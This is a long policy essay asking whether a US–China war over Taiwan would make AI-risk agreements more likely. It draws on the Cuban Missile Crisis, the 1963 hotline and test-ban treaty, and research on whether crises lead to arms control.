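# Whether a war over Taiwan would open a window for US–China agreements on AI risk

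## What is the claim, and what would count as a window?

Taiwan is a self-governing island that the People's Republic of China claims and the United States arms. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, which AI developers in both countries depend on. Would a war over the island make the two countries more or less likely to agree on how to limit the dangers of AI? Both outcomes have precedents. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a treaty banning most nuclear tests. After American and Chinese soldiers fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, their governments had no diplomatic relations for another quarter of a century.

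Neither country can keep out the AI dangers in question if they arise in the other. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) lists AI systems that help someone mount a cyber or biological attack, and systems that escape human control. Weapons that select their own targets could also choose the wrong ones and start or widen a war.

A window is a limited period in which two rivals can reach an agreement that they could not reach before and may not be able to reach later. A war means sustained fighting between American and Chinese forces. A blockade in which both navies hold their fire is a crisis, like the one over Cuba in 1962. Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from a crisis apply to a war.

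### The thesis, step by step

The crisis-as-catalyst thesis is the claim that a frightening crisis makes rivals agree on limits or safeguards that they had refused. Buchleiter, in *Crises as Catalysts* (2022), states it outright for nuclear weapons: the moments when nuclear war loomed largest have tended to set off moves towards arms control. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, carry the idea over to AI and expect that an AI crisis could create a "narrow opening" for rules that governments now refuse. Spelled out, the thesis is a chain:

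1. A close call frightens the leaders on both sides.
2. They blame the situation they were caught in as well as the enemy.
3. Opponents of a deal at home lose their veto for a while.
4. Someone already has a workable proposal.
5. Both sides sign before the fear fades.

All five links have to hold. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 17 per cent of the time. So a person can think every step is likely and still expect the chain to fail in most crises.

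### Where a war could break the chain

The Cuban crisis and the agreements that came after it were about nuclear weapons, whereas a war over Taiwan would be about an island. Leaders might come out of it terrified of missiles and of each other without having thought about AI, so the thesis also requires something in the war to make AI itself frightening. The most likely candidate is a near miss, where luck or someone's intervention prevents a disaster. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that war could well come for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes seriously the prospect of AI that matches people at most mental work. The premise about government attention is now dated, since both presidents discuss AI when they meet, but a war could still start and end without AI at its centre.

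Fighting puts the most strain on the second link, the one about blame. Wilkinson and colleagues compared crises that produced new rules with crises that didn't. Those that produced rules hurt all the major powers about equally. Those that didn't, with COVID-19 as the main example, had contested origins and let governments blame a culprit instead of admitting a shared weakness. In a war, each government would already have an enemy to blame. It would tell its public who fired first, and after thousands of deaths few politicians would want to add that a slow message or faulty software contributed. Attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an event and whether anyone intended it, would also be harder because much of the evidence would be on the enemy's servers.

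A war's effect on the domestic veto is less clear. Wars, like other emergencies, concentrate power in a few hands, which helps leaders get around opponents. But wars give influence to commanders and intelligence chiefs, and an American treaty still needs two thirds of the Senate. A senator who would have called a deal naive before the war could call it a reward for aggression afterwards.

Draft agreements survive wars fairly well, but a war threatens the contacts between specialists that keep a draft usable. In the 1963 case, according to Buchleiter, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had already worked out a limited test ban that needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and negotiators built on that. Wilkinson and colleagues give a peacetime example, in which an American-led draft on phasing down certain refrigerant gases was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment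 in 2016. Specialists on the two sides have to keep talking if a draft is to stay acceptable to both and keep up with a technology that changes every few months.

Timing would also be a problem. The Cuban crisis lasted thirteen days, so Kennedy and Khrushchev could turn to bargaining while they were still frightened. In a war, fear is highest during the fighting, when it is hardest to sign anything with the other side. By the ceasefire, prisoners, wrecked ports and rearmament would compete with AI for leaders' attention. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that even without a war, such openings close as attention shifts and interests become entrenched again.

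The chain could still hold. Buchleiter extends the thesis from a crisis to a war, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and reasons that military defeat might leave Vladimir Putin in need of stability and therefore ready to make concessions. But he thinks the chance that Putin would change course is remote and puts more hope in a successor. A war over Taiwan would also differ from the one in Ukraine because the United States and China would have killed each other's soldiers before negotiating. The United States supplies weapons to Ukraine but does not fight Russia, the country with which it would sign a nuclear agreement.

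### Three rungs of agreement

Some agreements would require far more of a government than others. Success with an easy one is only weak evidence that a hard one would succeed, so it helps to sort them into three levels of difficulty.

The lowest is a **channel**, an agreed way to pass urgent messages or report incidents. Each side gives up little to get one, because it limits nobody's weapons or technology. The nuclear example is the 1963 hotline. During the Cuban crisis, according to Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington had to send their messages by telegraph runner, and both governments concluded that ordinary diplomacy was too slow. The AI example is from September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

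A **declaratory commitment** is a stated promise about conduct with no means of checking it. China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first is one, though it is unilateral. Nobody outside Beijing can confirm that China's war plans match the policy, and the LessWrong post doubts that anyone can know whether it would hold in a war. For AI, the example is the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) both carry the broader wording that Chinese state media attributed to Xi,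 that AI should remain under human control. Without inspections, the two governments can leave such differences in wording unresolved.

The top category is a **verifiable limit**, a cap or ban that the other side can check is being observed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each side could check it through national technical means, using its own satellites, sensors and other instruments without entering the other's territory. Such limits have been proposed for AI, but none exists yet. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* suggests a conditional treaty that would restrict development only once a serious threat, such as loss of control, came close. Brundage and Werner would check a limit of that kind by tracking the use of computing power. The Economist's *America and China are weighing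 co-operation and competition* (May 2026) mentions inspections, or data centres that report their activity to an international body modelled on the nuclear one. AI limits are harder to check than a ban on open-air nuclear tests, which scatter fallout that other countries can sample, because AI training happens inside a building and looks from above much like any other computing.

### The test

Agreement after a war would not by itself show that the war had opened a window. The two governments might have agreed anyway, perhaps sooner. The comparison that matters is between two worlds that are alike until the day the fighting starts:

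P(agreement within five years | war) > P(agreement within five years | no war)

A war opens a window only if it makes an agreement more likely than it would have been in peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifiable limit has a 5 per cent chance in peace and a 10 per cent chance after a war. The war has then opened a window, even though agreement remains improbable. If instead a declaratory commitment has an 80 per cent chance in peace and a 60 per cent chance after a war, the war has made agreement less likely, but an observer who later saw the commitment signed could easily conclude that the war had helped.

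The two worlds must be alike before the war because wars tend to break out when relations are already bad. A comparison between a hostile pair of states that went to war and a friendly pair that didn't would make war look worse for diplomacy than it is.

The five-year period starts on the first day of fighting, so that both worlds get the same amount of time. Five years is generous compared with 1963, when the hotline and the test ban both came within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. If the period were much longer, almost any agreement would count, even one that had little to do with the war. For example, the United States and China came to terms in the 1970s, but hardly anyone credits the Korean War for that.

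Some outcomes would not count as a window even if they look like progress. If a war cuts the AI channel and the two sides later restore it, they are only back where they started. A peace settlement that shares out chips would not be an agreement on AI risk. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical settlement in which Washington loosens its export controls or gives Beijing access to chipmaking technology, which would change who can build powerful AI without making it any safer. A war that wrecked Taiwan's factories might slow AI down everywhere, which some people would welcome, but that would not be an agreement either.

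The US and China have already made some progress on AI risk in peacetime. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third of 2026, with a fourth expected in Miami in December, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the first two. On the two lower rungs, then, a war would have to improve on what the governments have already begun without one. A war could make the most difference on the top rung, but it would also have to overcome the most distrust there.

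### Who argues what

People who expect a shock to help are mostly thinking of accidents. Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind financial markets that freeze because of AI failures, autonomous weapons that cross a red line, or a system whose operators lose control of it. They do not discuss a war over Taiwan, and they call waiting for a crisis a second-best course. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told The Economist for *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that real momentum tends to come only "after a tragic accident", citing the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984 and Chernobyl in 1986. Both were accidents rather than attacks by one state on another, which made it much easier to move from assigning blame to writing rules.

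A larger group invokes the Cuban missile crisis for the opposite purpose, to argue for reaching a settlement without going through a crisis first. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, is the best-known of them, though his argument does not involve AI. In *China and the U.S.*, an excerpt from his book *The Avoidable War*, Rudd recalls that Washington and Moscow built a framework for their rivalry after the "near-death experience" of 1962 and asks why Washington and Beijing could not do the same in less trying circumstances. His framework would include procedures for each side's red lines over Taiwan and would rest on verification rather than trust. Axios' *Former Australian PM Kevin Rudd on U.S.-China "managed competition"* (2022) reports his practical proposal that senior officials discuss in advance how each country would react to a naval blockade, a cyberattack or the seizure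 of one of Taiwan's small outlying islands.

Daly and Litwak (2024), in *How to manage and de-risk an emerging Cold War II with China*, call Taiwan the epicentre of a new Cold War and want talks to begin at once, without preconditions, and to continue through any crises. Brundage and Werner place the policy window for AI in peacetime, before Beijing puts its full industrial capacity behind the technology, and want to avoid an "AI Cuban Missile Crisis". Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition is itself the reason to talk now. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson calls for the kind of doctrine and arms control that steadied the Cold War to be applied to AI. All of these writers approve of what followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. People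 sometimes cite them in support of the catalyst thesis, but one can share their view and still think that a war would ruin any chance of repeating what followed.

In *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?* (2024), Sarah Bidgood, a scholar of nuclear diplomacy, argues that the historical record does not support the thesis that nuclear crises lead to arms control. She argues that a crisis can even set arms control back, depending on what leaders already believed about the danger and their rival.

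I found no published work arguing that a war over Taiwan would make US–China agreements on AI risk more likely. The closest text, a LessWrong post, predicts that if leaders recognised the power of AI during such a war, they would probably attack chip factories and data centres and start secret crash programmes, leaving little room for coordination. Its author disclaims any expertise on China and calls these thoughts mostly speculation.

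## Did the Cuban Missile Crisis cause the 1963 agreements?

The idea that crises prompt agreements is appealing mostly because of what happened in the year after Soviet missiles were discovered in Cuba in October 1962. The crisis very probably caused the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Its role in the test ban is harder to determine, because the two governments had been arguing about a ban since the 1950s, and the Soviet concession that produced the treaty came eight months after the crisis ended.

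### From the crisis to the treaty

During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), at one of the worst moments Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and were basing decisions on guesses about what Moscow wanted. By 28 October both leaders were bypassing diplomatic channels. Khrushchev broadcast his message that day, and Kennedy answered before the official text reached him. The White House released his answer at 4.35 p.m., but the cable to Moscow, reproduced in the Center for History Education's *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), is marked 5.03, so the press received the answer before the US embassy did.

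In those two messages, Khrushchev and Kennedy were already discussing arms control beyond Cuba. Khrushchev wanted to keep exchanging views on banning nuclear weapons and on general disarmament. In a passage printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kennedy replied that they should give priority to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban".

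The United States proposed the hotline on 12 December, in a paper for the disarmament talks in Geneva. A week later Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that, with Cuba settled, they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. This was a real concession, because Moscow had refused to admit any inspectors since late 1961. Washington had long said it needed them to tell a small underground test from an earthquake.

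Khrushchev seems to have thought that his offer would settle the matter, because he believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately named about that number to a Soviet deputy minister. Kennedy replied on 28 December, in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), that the only number Dean remembered mentioning was eight to ten. James Goodby, who worked on the test ban at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thinks Khrushchev had risked his standing with the military and the Politburo to make the offer. By Goodby's account in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, talks in New York in January 1963 made things worse. The Soviet delegates would discuss only the number of inspections. The Americans and the British hinted that they could accept fewer than before but wanted to discuss how inspections would work. The talks broke up at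 the end of the month, with Khrushchev deeply offended.

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, revived the negotiations. On 16 March he wrote to Kennedy that the Geneva talks were deadlocked and suggested, among other ideas, sending special emissaries to Moscow. The State Department distrusted the letter, and Kennedy's first reply was cool. After a second letter and a telephone call, he and Kennedy sent Khrushchev a joint proposal on 15 April. When their ambassadors delivered it on 24 April, Khrushchev spent most of the meeting complaining about New York. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, concluded the same day that Khrushchev would not change his position. Two weeks later, however, Khrushchev accepted the emissaries in another letter full of complaints.

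Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who campaigned against nuclear tests, also carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev while the official talks were stuck. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy*, credits him with a part in the breakthrough that led to the treaty ("Track II" means contacts outside government).

On 10 June Kennedy spoke at American University. He called for an easing of the Cold War, announced the Moscow talks and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 20 June American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva signed the hotline agreement. On 2 July Khrushchev said in East Berlin that he could accept a ban that left out underground tests. According to Goodby, this was the first time the Soviet side had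 not also asked for a pause in underground tests as part of the bargain.

The treaty talks then opened in Moscow on 15 July and ended ten days later, and the three governments signed on 5 August. The hotline went into service on 30 August. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October 1963.

### The argument over inspectors

For most of this period the two sides haggled over how many inspection visits to allow in the Soviet Union each year. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, American officials wanted to inspect about a fifth of the unidentified tremors that instruments would record there each year, which came to 20 visits. The table shows how the positions changed. The April offer comes from a newspaper report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers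 Past), which relied on unnamed sources.

| Period | Inspections a year sought by the West | Inspections a year acceptable to Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 12 to 20 | Usually 3, then none from late 1961 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawing the offer |
| July 1963 | Demand dropped, along with the ban on underground tests | None |

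If the April report was right, the two governments differed by one or two inspections a year, and they still could not agree, six months after nearly going to war. Kennedy had been willing to consider six or even five if the Soviets agreed on how inspections would work. He also had to consider the Senate, which Goodby believes would never have approved two or three after hearing for years that the country needed twenty. Khrushchev disliked the idea of inspectors and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

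The locations were as hard to settle as the number of inspections. Khrushchev wanted to limit inspections to earthquake zones, but Kennedy pointed out that a tremor would be most suspicious where earthquakes are rare. Khrushchev also offered sites for three unmanned seismic stations, but all were outside the zones where most earthquakes happen, which is where Kennedy thought the instruments would be most useful.

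Some of the quarrel also came from a mistake. In January 1959 American government scientists announced that new data from underground tests showed that tests were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than they had thought. Soviet scientists disputed this, and they were right. The Air Force office behind the new analysis had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and its work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

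All of these problems were about underground tests. A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters fallout and sends out sound waves and electromagnetic signals. An underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, as an earthquake does, and a country could cheat by setting off the bomb in a large cavern to muffle the shock. Western and Soviet scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (the power of a thousand tons of TNT), but only 90 per cent of underground tests of five kilotons or more.

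The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty so that each side could verify it through national technical means. The CIA doubted that anyone could verify a complete ban but was satisfied that it could monitor this one. Because the treaty required no inspections, Khrushchev did not have to admit inspectors and Kennedy did not have to defend a low number of inspections to the Senate. Neither had to change his position on inspections. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that on the first day of the Moscow talks, Khrushchev was still comparing American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

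Monitoring by instrument still left some doubt. In June 1963 American sensors picked up signals that might have come from a Soviet atmospheric test. Thompson wanted a public statement, but Kennedy took Macmillan's advice to say nothing. A leader who wanted the talks to fail could have used the same signals to end them.

### How much of this was Cuba's doing?

The link between the crisis and the hotline is fairly easy to trace. Communication during the crisis had been slow and garbled, and in December 1962 the United States proposed a remedy in a paper titled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls it no coincidence that the agreement came months after the crisis.

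The idea of a hotline was older than the crisis. Miller dates it to 1958 at the latest, and *Hotline*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, records a Soviet proposal for better communication between heads of government in July 1962, three months before the crisis. Some kind of link might therefore have been set up without the crisis. But an idea that had produced no agreement in four years led to one within eight months of the crisis, and it's hard to think of anything else in those months that would explain the change. It also helped that a hotline cost little and threatened nobody. The Soviet government accepted it on 5 April 1963, when the test-ban talks were close to their lowest point.

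The hotline between the two governments was a pair of teleprinters, not a red telephone (Smithsonian Magazine, *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone in the White House*, 2013). Messages from Washington went by cable through London and Copenhagen, and there was also a radio circuit. The hotline's most dramatic early use came in June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire between Israel and Arab states that the Soviet Union supported. Some were reassuring, but in one the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action and warned of a clash that would end in "a grave catastrophe". President Johnson responded by sending the Sixth Fleet towards Syria. Miller also cites the strategist Desmond Ball's 1991 judgement that the hotline was not designed to work in a war. Washington and Moscow have never fought each other, so it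 has not been tested in those conditions.

The test ban is a harder case, though several pieces of evidence do point to the crisis. The talks that began in 1958 had produced no treaty by October 1962, but there was one nine months later. Khrushchev linked the crisis to a test ban in his December letter. He and Leonid Brezhnev did so again later that month in their New Year greeting, *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy* (1962), which said the world now expected energetic efforts on problems that could lead to new crises. The greeting made no commitment, but the December letter came with an offer that reversed a Soviet refusal. Goodby reports a general view that Cuba was the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest in a ban, after he had seemed to lose interest in 1960.

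But much of what went into the treaty predated the crisis. Public anger about fallout began in 1954, when an American test in the Pacific was nearly twice as powerful as its designers expected. It contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in 1955, President Eisenhower endorsed the idea in 1957, and from late 1958 the two countries and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated. In the spring of 1960 they were close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests, with a temporary halt to those as well.

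Then, on 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, which ended the chance of settling the rest at a summit in Paris that month. Khrushchev broke the halt in testing in September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. So two crises had set the test ban back before a third apparently helped it, which fits Bidgood's argument that crises have no dependable effect on arms control.

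The limited treaty had also been proposed before anyone in Washington knew about the missiles in Cuba. Eisenhower suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan did so in September 1961. On 27 August 1962 their delegations in Geneva introduced a complete draft. The Soviet delegation rejected it immediately, but it became the basis of the treaty eleven months later. A month after that rejection, Kennedy and Khrushchev were discussing an atmospheric ban through a secret channel. Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, describe a letter in which the Soviet leadership understood Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, to have said that Washington would accept a long pause in underground testing once such a ban was signed. Moscow wanted that pause, partly because it expected American and British scientists to be better at testing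 underground. An explanation of the treaty therefore has to account for why Khrushchev gave up the pause in July 1963.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, traces the 1963 agreements to concerns about Germany. He argues that the superpowers used arms control mainly to contain problems that might drag them into a war, the most dangerous being the prospect of a West German bomb. Soviet leaders had pressed the West over Berlin largely because they feared that prospect. Kennedy had considered trading a West German promise to stay non-nuclear for Soviet guarantees in Berlin, but he did not want to force the issue on an ally. The test ban achieved much of what that trade would have, but less openly. Signatories could not test in the atmosphere, which made a first bomb much harder to develop. In the talks around the ban, American and Soviet officials also reached an unwritten understanding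 that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and West Berlin would be left alone.

Cameron does give the missile crisis a role, arguing that failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation had run its course, and that only then could Kennedy take up the German question. In this account, one side had tried a policy and lost. The catalyst thesis is somewhat different, since it attributes the agreements to fear on both sides. In November 1962, Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the United States had got its way because its forces were superior, and that the West should strengthen them further. Kennedy was probably both frightened by the crisis and convinced that strength had won it.

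China gave both governments another motive for a test ban. Kennedy expected a Chinese bomb soon and thought a treaty with Moscow would pressure Beijing, or at least isolate it. He told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond, but Harriman came to believe that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to expose China as the country that refused to cooperate. The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing was reaching its peak that month, and Khrushchev timed the talks to follow his meetings with a Chinese delegation. The quarrel's effect on him had been hard to predict. In March Thompson had thought it would leave Khrushchev too preoccupied to deal with a test ban.

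The timing also makes it harder to argue that fear produced the agreements. Fear should have been greatest in the winter after the crisis, but that winter the talks fell apart over a misunderstanding about a number. They recovered after Macmillan's letters, the offer of emissaries and Kennedy's speech. Fear was far from enough on its own, though it may still have helped by making Kennedy and Macmillan keep trying when Khrushchev was sulking, and by keeping a private correspondence going.

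There was probably a decent chance of a limited test ban by 1967 even without the Cuban crisis, because there was a finished draft, public pressure over fallout, and a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. Goodby thinks that without the agency he worked for and Macmillan's repeated urging, the decisions would probably have slipped into Kennedy's expected second term. He is not neutral about that agency, but his estimate is useful because a treaty in 1965 or 1966 would still have fallen within five years of the crisis.

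That assumes delay would have been harmless, and it might not have been. Kennedy was killed six weeks after the treaty came into force. Within a few days in October 1964, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him and China tested its first bomb, which the treaty could then no longer prevent. Even if the crisis only brought the treaty forward by a year or two, that may have saved the treaty. The crisis probably raised the odds of a test ban, but they were already fairly high, and this effect is much less clear than its effect on the odds of a hotline.

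### What went on as before

The treaty moved nuclear testing underground, where it continued for three more decades. As late as July 1963, the heads of the American armed services each thought the limited ban was against the national interest, and their opposition in the Senate hearings could have defeated it. Kennedy won them over by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the ban might increase the American lead, since the United States was better at testing underground.

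Ending the visible tests also weakened the protest movement, which Kimball and Boese think reduced the pressure for a complete ban and for other arms control. An essay in The New York Review of Books calls the treaty a bonanza for the military and its suppliers. It blames the underground programme for two new technologies in particular, missiles with several warheads and missile defences. This may exaggerate the treaty's role, since both sides would presumably have worked on these weapons anyway, but the treaty did nothing to stop them.

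The crisis also did not make the Soviet Union content with a smaller arsenal. By the end of the 1960s, it was rapidly expanding its long-range missile force to catch up with the United States. When the two countries froze the numbers in 1972, the Soviet Union had 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States had 1,056. Goodby traces Khrushchev's emphasis on nuclear weapons to the U-2 affair of 1960, which had revealed how far behind the Soviet Union was. The humiliation in Cuba may have confirmed a decision he had already made. This earlier history counts against attributing the whole build-up to the crisis, as it does with the test ban.

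China and France, the two countries that most resented this agreement between the superpowers, refused to sign the treaty and went on to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. China denounced it as "a dirty fraud", according to Time's *Cold War*, a news report from that summer. China held 22 more atmospheric tests after its first, the last in 1980, and France held 50 in the South Pacific.

Some historians ask whether the superpowers could have achieved more at the time. Mastny (2008), in the subtitle of *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, asks whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, the relaxation of tension that came in the following decade. Khrushchev did want more. The day after the talks ended, he said that the treaty would not end the arms race or remove the danger of war, and he called for a non-aggression pact between East and West (Realtime1960s, *Khrushchev sees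 possible end to cold war*). Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, had given that idea only lip service in Moscow. West Germany feared that such a pact would raise East Germany's standing and make reunification harder.

A bigger deal was possible in principle, but it's difficult to see who would have won approval for it in Washington. A complete test ban needed inspectors whom Khrushchev would not admit, and a non-aggression pact needed the consent of an ally that was already upset. Kennedy won the Senate vote on the partial ban 80 to 19, but the treaty let the weapons laboratories continue their work, and the vote followed a public campaign and the grudging approval of the Joint Chiefs. Conditions in 1963 allowed a hotline and a partial ban, and may not have allowed much more.

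### The conditions of 1963

The worry about other countries' bombs gave Washington and Moscow a reason to agree. Four conditions let them act on it, and each is something to look for in other crises and in a war:

- The two countries had not fought a war. A Soviet missile killed an American pilot over Cuba, but the armies never met, and neither leader had to justify a treaty to thousands of bereaved families.
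- Both leaders were still in office. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come through the crisis together, each knew that the other had backed away from war, and they were already writing to each other.
- A draft was ready. Because American officials had written one before the crisis, the negotiators needed only ten days once Khrushchev changed his mind.
- There was a cheap way to check. With national technical means, the governments did not have to trust each other, and they kept out of the treaty the one kind of test for which they would have needed to.

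## Do crises usually lead to agreements between rivals?

Agreements followed several of the Cold War's most dangerous moments. But Washington and Moscow signed agreements so often that one would probably have followed a month without a crisis too. Sarah Bidgood's research suggests that leaders rarely come to value arms control because of a crisis, although a crisis can help a leader who already does. Some accidents, such as Chernobyl, have led to treaties faster, mostly when governments could not treat the damage as an attack by a rival.

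### What a scare teaches

The usual explanation for the agreements of 1963 is that the leaders learned from their fear during the Cuban missile crisis. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the crisis shook Kennedy and Khrushchev deeply and so gave them their first push towards real nuclear arms control. In the Arms Control Association's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the political scientist Graham Allison writes that Kennedy's main lesson was that the two superpowers had to accept mutual constraints.

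Political scientists call this kind of change nuclear learning. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) looked for it in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the kinds of forces that deterrence requires. He found different amounts of learning in each. He also argued that what officials had learned helped to produce agreements, and that working under the rules of those agreements taught them more.

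Nye separated simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it rethinks the ends. The Washington–Moscow hotline required only simple learning, because Kennedy and Khrushchev could see that they needed a faster way to exchange messages without changing what they had wanted before the Cuban missile crisis. Nye's account doesn't depend on crises, since officials can also learn from ten years of talks or a run of small accidents.

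Bidgood tests the more popular version, in which coming close to nuclear war alerts leaders to the danger. Her practical concern is whether the United States and Russia would return to negotiations only after another Cuban missile crisis. Her doctoral dissertation at King's College London examined how Cold War nuclear crises affected US–Soviet arms control, according to *Sarah Bidgood*, a profile by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. If leaders learn from crises, their views should change after one, so she looks at the policies they pursued afterward and uses archives to establish what they believed before they took office. She also draws on psychologists' work on wake-up calls.

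Bidgood (2025), in *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, reports that arms control followed some crises but not others, and that leaders' views changed little in office. When arms control did follow, she credits leaders who already believed it could prevent nuclear war. Kennedy had supported arms control long before the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in her account the crisis gave him a better chance to act on that belief. A president who thought a stronger deterrent was the best way to prevent war could respond to the same crisis by building more weapons.

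A crisis can also do damage that even a leader who supports arms control has to repair. Bidgood (2022), in *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility*, describes the mistrust that lingered after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy told Khrushchev that the discovery of the missiles had been a "deep and dangerous shock" to the American government and people. She therefore thinks that voters who want arms control would do better to elect someone who already believes in it than to hope that events will change a sceptic's mind. IGCC's *Postdoc Conference Considers How Policymakers Will Tackle the Risks of Tomorrow* (2026) reports the same finding from her latest presentation.

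Bidgood only partly rejects the thesis that crises lead to agreements. She disputes that fear changes minds, but accepts that a crisis can open a window for someone whose mind is already made up. Her later talk, *Why Leaders Pursue Arms Control*, was to present a theory of how crises and beliefs work together, according to its abstract. If she is right, crises could have large effects that cancel out on average. Suppose that a crisis raised the chance of an agreement by 20 percentage points under half of all leaders and lowered it by 20 points under the other half. A historian who averaged over all crises would find no effect, even though each crisis had changed the chance of an agreement by 20 points. The effect of a war over Taiwan on the chance of an AI agreement would then depend heavily on what the American and Chinese leaders thought about AI risk before the fighting started.

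Bidgood's explanation fits Kennedy better than Khrushchev, whose concession made the test ban possible. If Cameron is right that failure in Cuba put Khrushchev off confrontation, he did learn something from the crisis, but only that his gamble had failed. In her talks and interviews, Bidgood also doesn't list every crisis she compared or explain how she classified each one, so it is hard for others to check how often the wake-up call failed.

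The theory is even harder to apply to leaders now in power. Bidgood warns that without declassified records nobody can say very accurately what Trump, Putin or Xi believes about nuclear risk, and that American researchers may never see the Russian or Chinese files. In November 2025 she noted that Trump had often spoken of his fear of nuclear weapons and had said he did not want New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, to expire. She added that it was hard to tell whether anything would come of these statements. The treaty expired three months later. An analyst quoted by Carnegie Corporation of New York says arms control has "frayed and crumbled" as relations between the major powers have worsened. Presidents' peacetime statements about AI may be an equally poor guide to what they would sign.

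### Four Cold War crises

A simple count makes the wake-up story persuasive but proves little. A crisis counts as a yes if, within three years of its peak, both governments signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war or to limit nuclear weapons or their spread, even if ratification failed. A stricter version of this rule counts only verifiable limits.

The Berlin crisis peaked in October 1961, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in the newly divided city. The 1973 alert came at the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Nixon he might send troops to enforce a ceasefire, and American officials responded by putting their forces on alert worldwide, including nuclear forces. Able Archer was a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officers feared was cover for a real attack.

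| Crisis | First agreement | Months later | Verifiable limit within three years? | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, October 1961 | Hotline, June 1963 | 20 | Yes, the Limited Test Ban Treaty | The Cuban crisis came in between |
| Cuba, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963 | 8 | Yes, the Limited Test Ban Treaty | Test-ban talks had begun in 1958 |
| Middle East alert, October 1973 | Cap on the size of underground tests, July 1974 | 8 | Yes, a cut in permitted missile-defence sites | The two sides had signed agreements every year since 1971 |
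| Able Archer, November 1983 | Hotline upgrade, July 1984 | 8 | No | Reagan had proposed the upgrade in May 1983 |

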